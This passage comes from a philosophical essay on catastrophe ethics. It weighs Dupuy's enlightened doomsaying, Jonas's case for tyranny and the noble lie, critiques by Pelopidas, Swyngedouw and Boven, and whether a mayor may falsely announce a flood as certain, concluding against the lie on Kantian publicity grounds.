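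A project can also go ahead without everyone's consent. The council can impose the levee charge by majority vote and buy out the company's right to drain the marshes. Governments have combined pressure and payment internationally too, as with the fund under the Montreal Protocol. But no world council can outvote a large oil-exporting country, and compensating one would be very expensive. Dupuy and Grinbaum's test of agreement would make compensation even more expensive, because a company with a veto can hold out for more money.

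According to Shores, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas complained in *De l'incrédulité à l'action* (2008) that Dupuy never translates his ideas into political terms. People who notice how difficult the method would be to carry out may do nothing and trust to luck. Pelopidas also argued that people seem to need to have lived through a very severe catastrophe before they can fear one enough, but such a catastrophe is what they are trying to avoid.

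The second criticism is too strong as a general rule, because a disaster in one place can prompt people elsewhere to prepare. Californians paid for levees after watching New Orleans flood. The criticism is more serious for a global catastrophe, because everyone would be affected and nobody could learn from it in time to prepare.

Dupuy concedes the first criticism, writing that "enlightened doomsaying is not a blueprint for political action". But he recommends his view of time because it is useful, not because it is true, so he has to consider how it would be used, even if a philosopher can reasonably leave the details to politicians. Ongoing normative assessment goes some way towards a political method, since it gives institutions something to do, but it doesn't settle who chooses the catastrophe or what happens to people who refuse to accept the choice.

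### Power in the name of a catastrophe

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas asked which political system could best impose the sacrifices that future generations might require. He saw advantages in a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny, because it could take unpopular measures without voters' consent. He also wondered whether such a government might have to deceive its people, as Plato had proposed with his "noble lie" to keep citizens loyal. Jonas speculated that leaders might one day need to present austerity as the road to a better world, so that people would act from hope on a policy their leaders had adopted from fear. He was comparing dangerous options, but he took both tyranny and deception seriously.

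Jonas's tyranny would struggle to be "well-informed", because a tyrant's officials have reasons to hide bad news. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. The Indian economist Amartya Sen reports that when the resulting famine was at its worst, the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. Tens of millions of people died. Sen observed that no substantial famine had occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, partly because newspapers report hunger early and governments fear the next election. Democracies have done less well against slow dangers that do not make the news. Still, Jonas's tyranny would gain the power to act on warnings but lose the free press as a source of them.

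Apocalyptic language can restrict politics even where elections continue. The Belgian geographer Erik Swyngedouw argued in *Apocalypse Forever?* (2010) that campaigners present climate change as a threat to humanity as a whole, with carbon dioxide as the common enemy. If everyone is in the same danger, the remaining questions seem technical, to be settled by experts and markets, and disagreements about who caused the problem or what kind of economy people want seem a waste of time. Swyngedouw accepts that the climate is changing but objects to a consensus that leaves the existing economic order alone. He later added that for many poor people the catastrophe has already arrived. Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, similarly treats whether a catastrophe lies ahead or is already under way as important to whether thinking about it can make people act.

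Shores doubts that people could agree on a picture of the disaster, while Swyngedouw worries that such agreement could end political argument. Alarm about the climate has not ended it in the United States, where the parties disagree even about the danger. Residents of a town who agree about a flood can still disagree about who should pay for the levee, or whether the town should force the company to restore the marshes instead. Swyngedouw's warning applies when the people who describe the flood present one remedy as part of the description. The council can guard against this by publishing the flood forecast separately and putting several plans to a vote.

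Governments have also used feared futures to justify harming people who have done nothing yet. Boven's *The Site of Initiative* lists the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, drone attacks on suspected terrorists in Pakistan, and the spread of surveillance cameras, all of which follow the killer judge's reasoning. It also lists the preventive killing of 30 million birds in the Netherlands during an avian flu outbreak in 2003, but that case is different because the virus was already spreading and vets could test for it.

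Boven wants to distinguish credible pictures of a future catastrophe from incredible ones, and borrows the French philosopher Paul Ricœur's distinction between imagination that keeps a critical distance from reality and imagination that loses that distance. The distinction is sensible but hard for a frightened government to apply. Independent inspection is a more practical safeguard. United Nations inspectors had to leave Iraq ahead of the invasion before they had finished their search, and the invaders later found no stockpiles of the weapons they had feared. Enlightened doomsaying has no safeguard of its own. A leader who believes an attack is fated will see little reason to wait, even though waiting might show her that she was wrong.

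### Announcing as certain what one hopes to avoid

The mayor faces a smaller version of Jonas's question about deception. She believes the town can avoid the flood, and she has to decide whether she may tell residents that the flood is certain so that they will pay.

Dupuy's own theory gives a mayor a reason not to announce a future flood as certain. He holds that the future is necessary, but only once it has happened. *MAD Thinking* explains this with the example of rain. When the air pressure and temperature are right, it has to rain, but people can see that the conditions were right only after the rain has started. On this view, the mayor cannot know that the flood had to come until it arrives.

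The mayor might still defend the announcement as a lie that saves lives, but even a useful lie on this scale would tend to require the tyranny as well. A levee takes years to build, and changing how people use energy takes decades. Engineers and journalists would find out the real figures in that time, and she could protect the lie only by silencing them. Most people would forgive a ship's officer who exaggerated the danger to get passengers into the lifeboats, because that emergency lasts an hour and the passengers can question him afterwards.

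Exaggerating the certainty of a threat can make later warnings easier to doubt, as happened in Britain after the Iraq war. An official inquiry led by Sir John Chilcot concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons "with a certainty that was not justified". In 2013, after a real chemical attack in Syria, the House of Commons refused to support military action. The prime minister, David Cameron, said that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion, though members of parliament also had other reasons for voting as they did.

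Kant wrote in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the principle behind it can't be made public. Suppose the mayor publishes hers: "I will tell you that the flood is certain whenever I think that this will make you pay to prevent it." Residents then learn nothing about the river from her warnings, because she would give them whether the danger was large or small. Someone who sets her kitchen clock ten minutes fast has the same problem, because she knows what she has done and within a week starts subtracting the ten minutes.

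A mayor who sincerely believed in projected time would not be lying, but residents would still want to know what she would have said without that belief. A forecast that accounts for residents' reactions still works when they know its purpose, and so does an exercise in which some of them speak for people living in 2060. The mayor can also announce a design flood and publish the reasons for choosing it. Residents who think such a flood unlikely can then check the reasons and vote on the charge.
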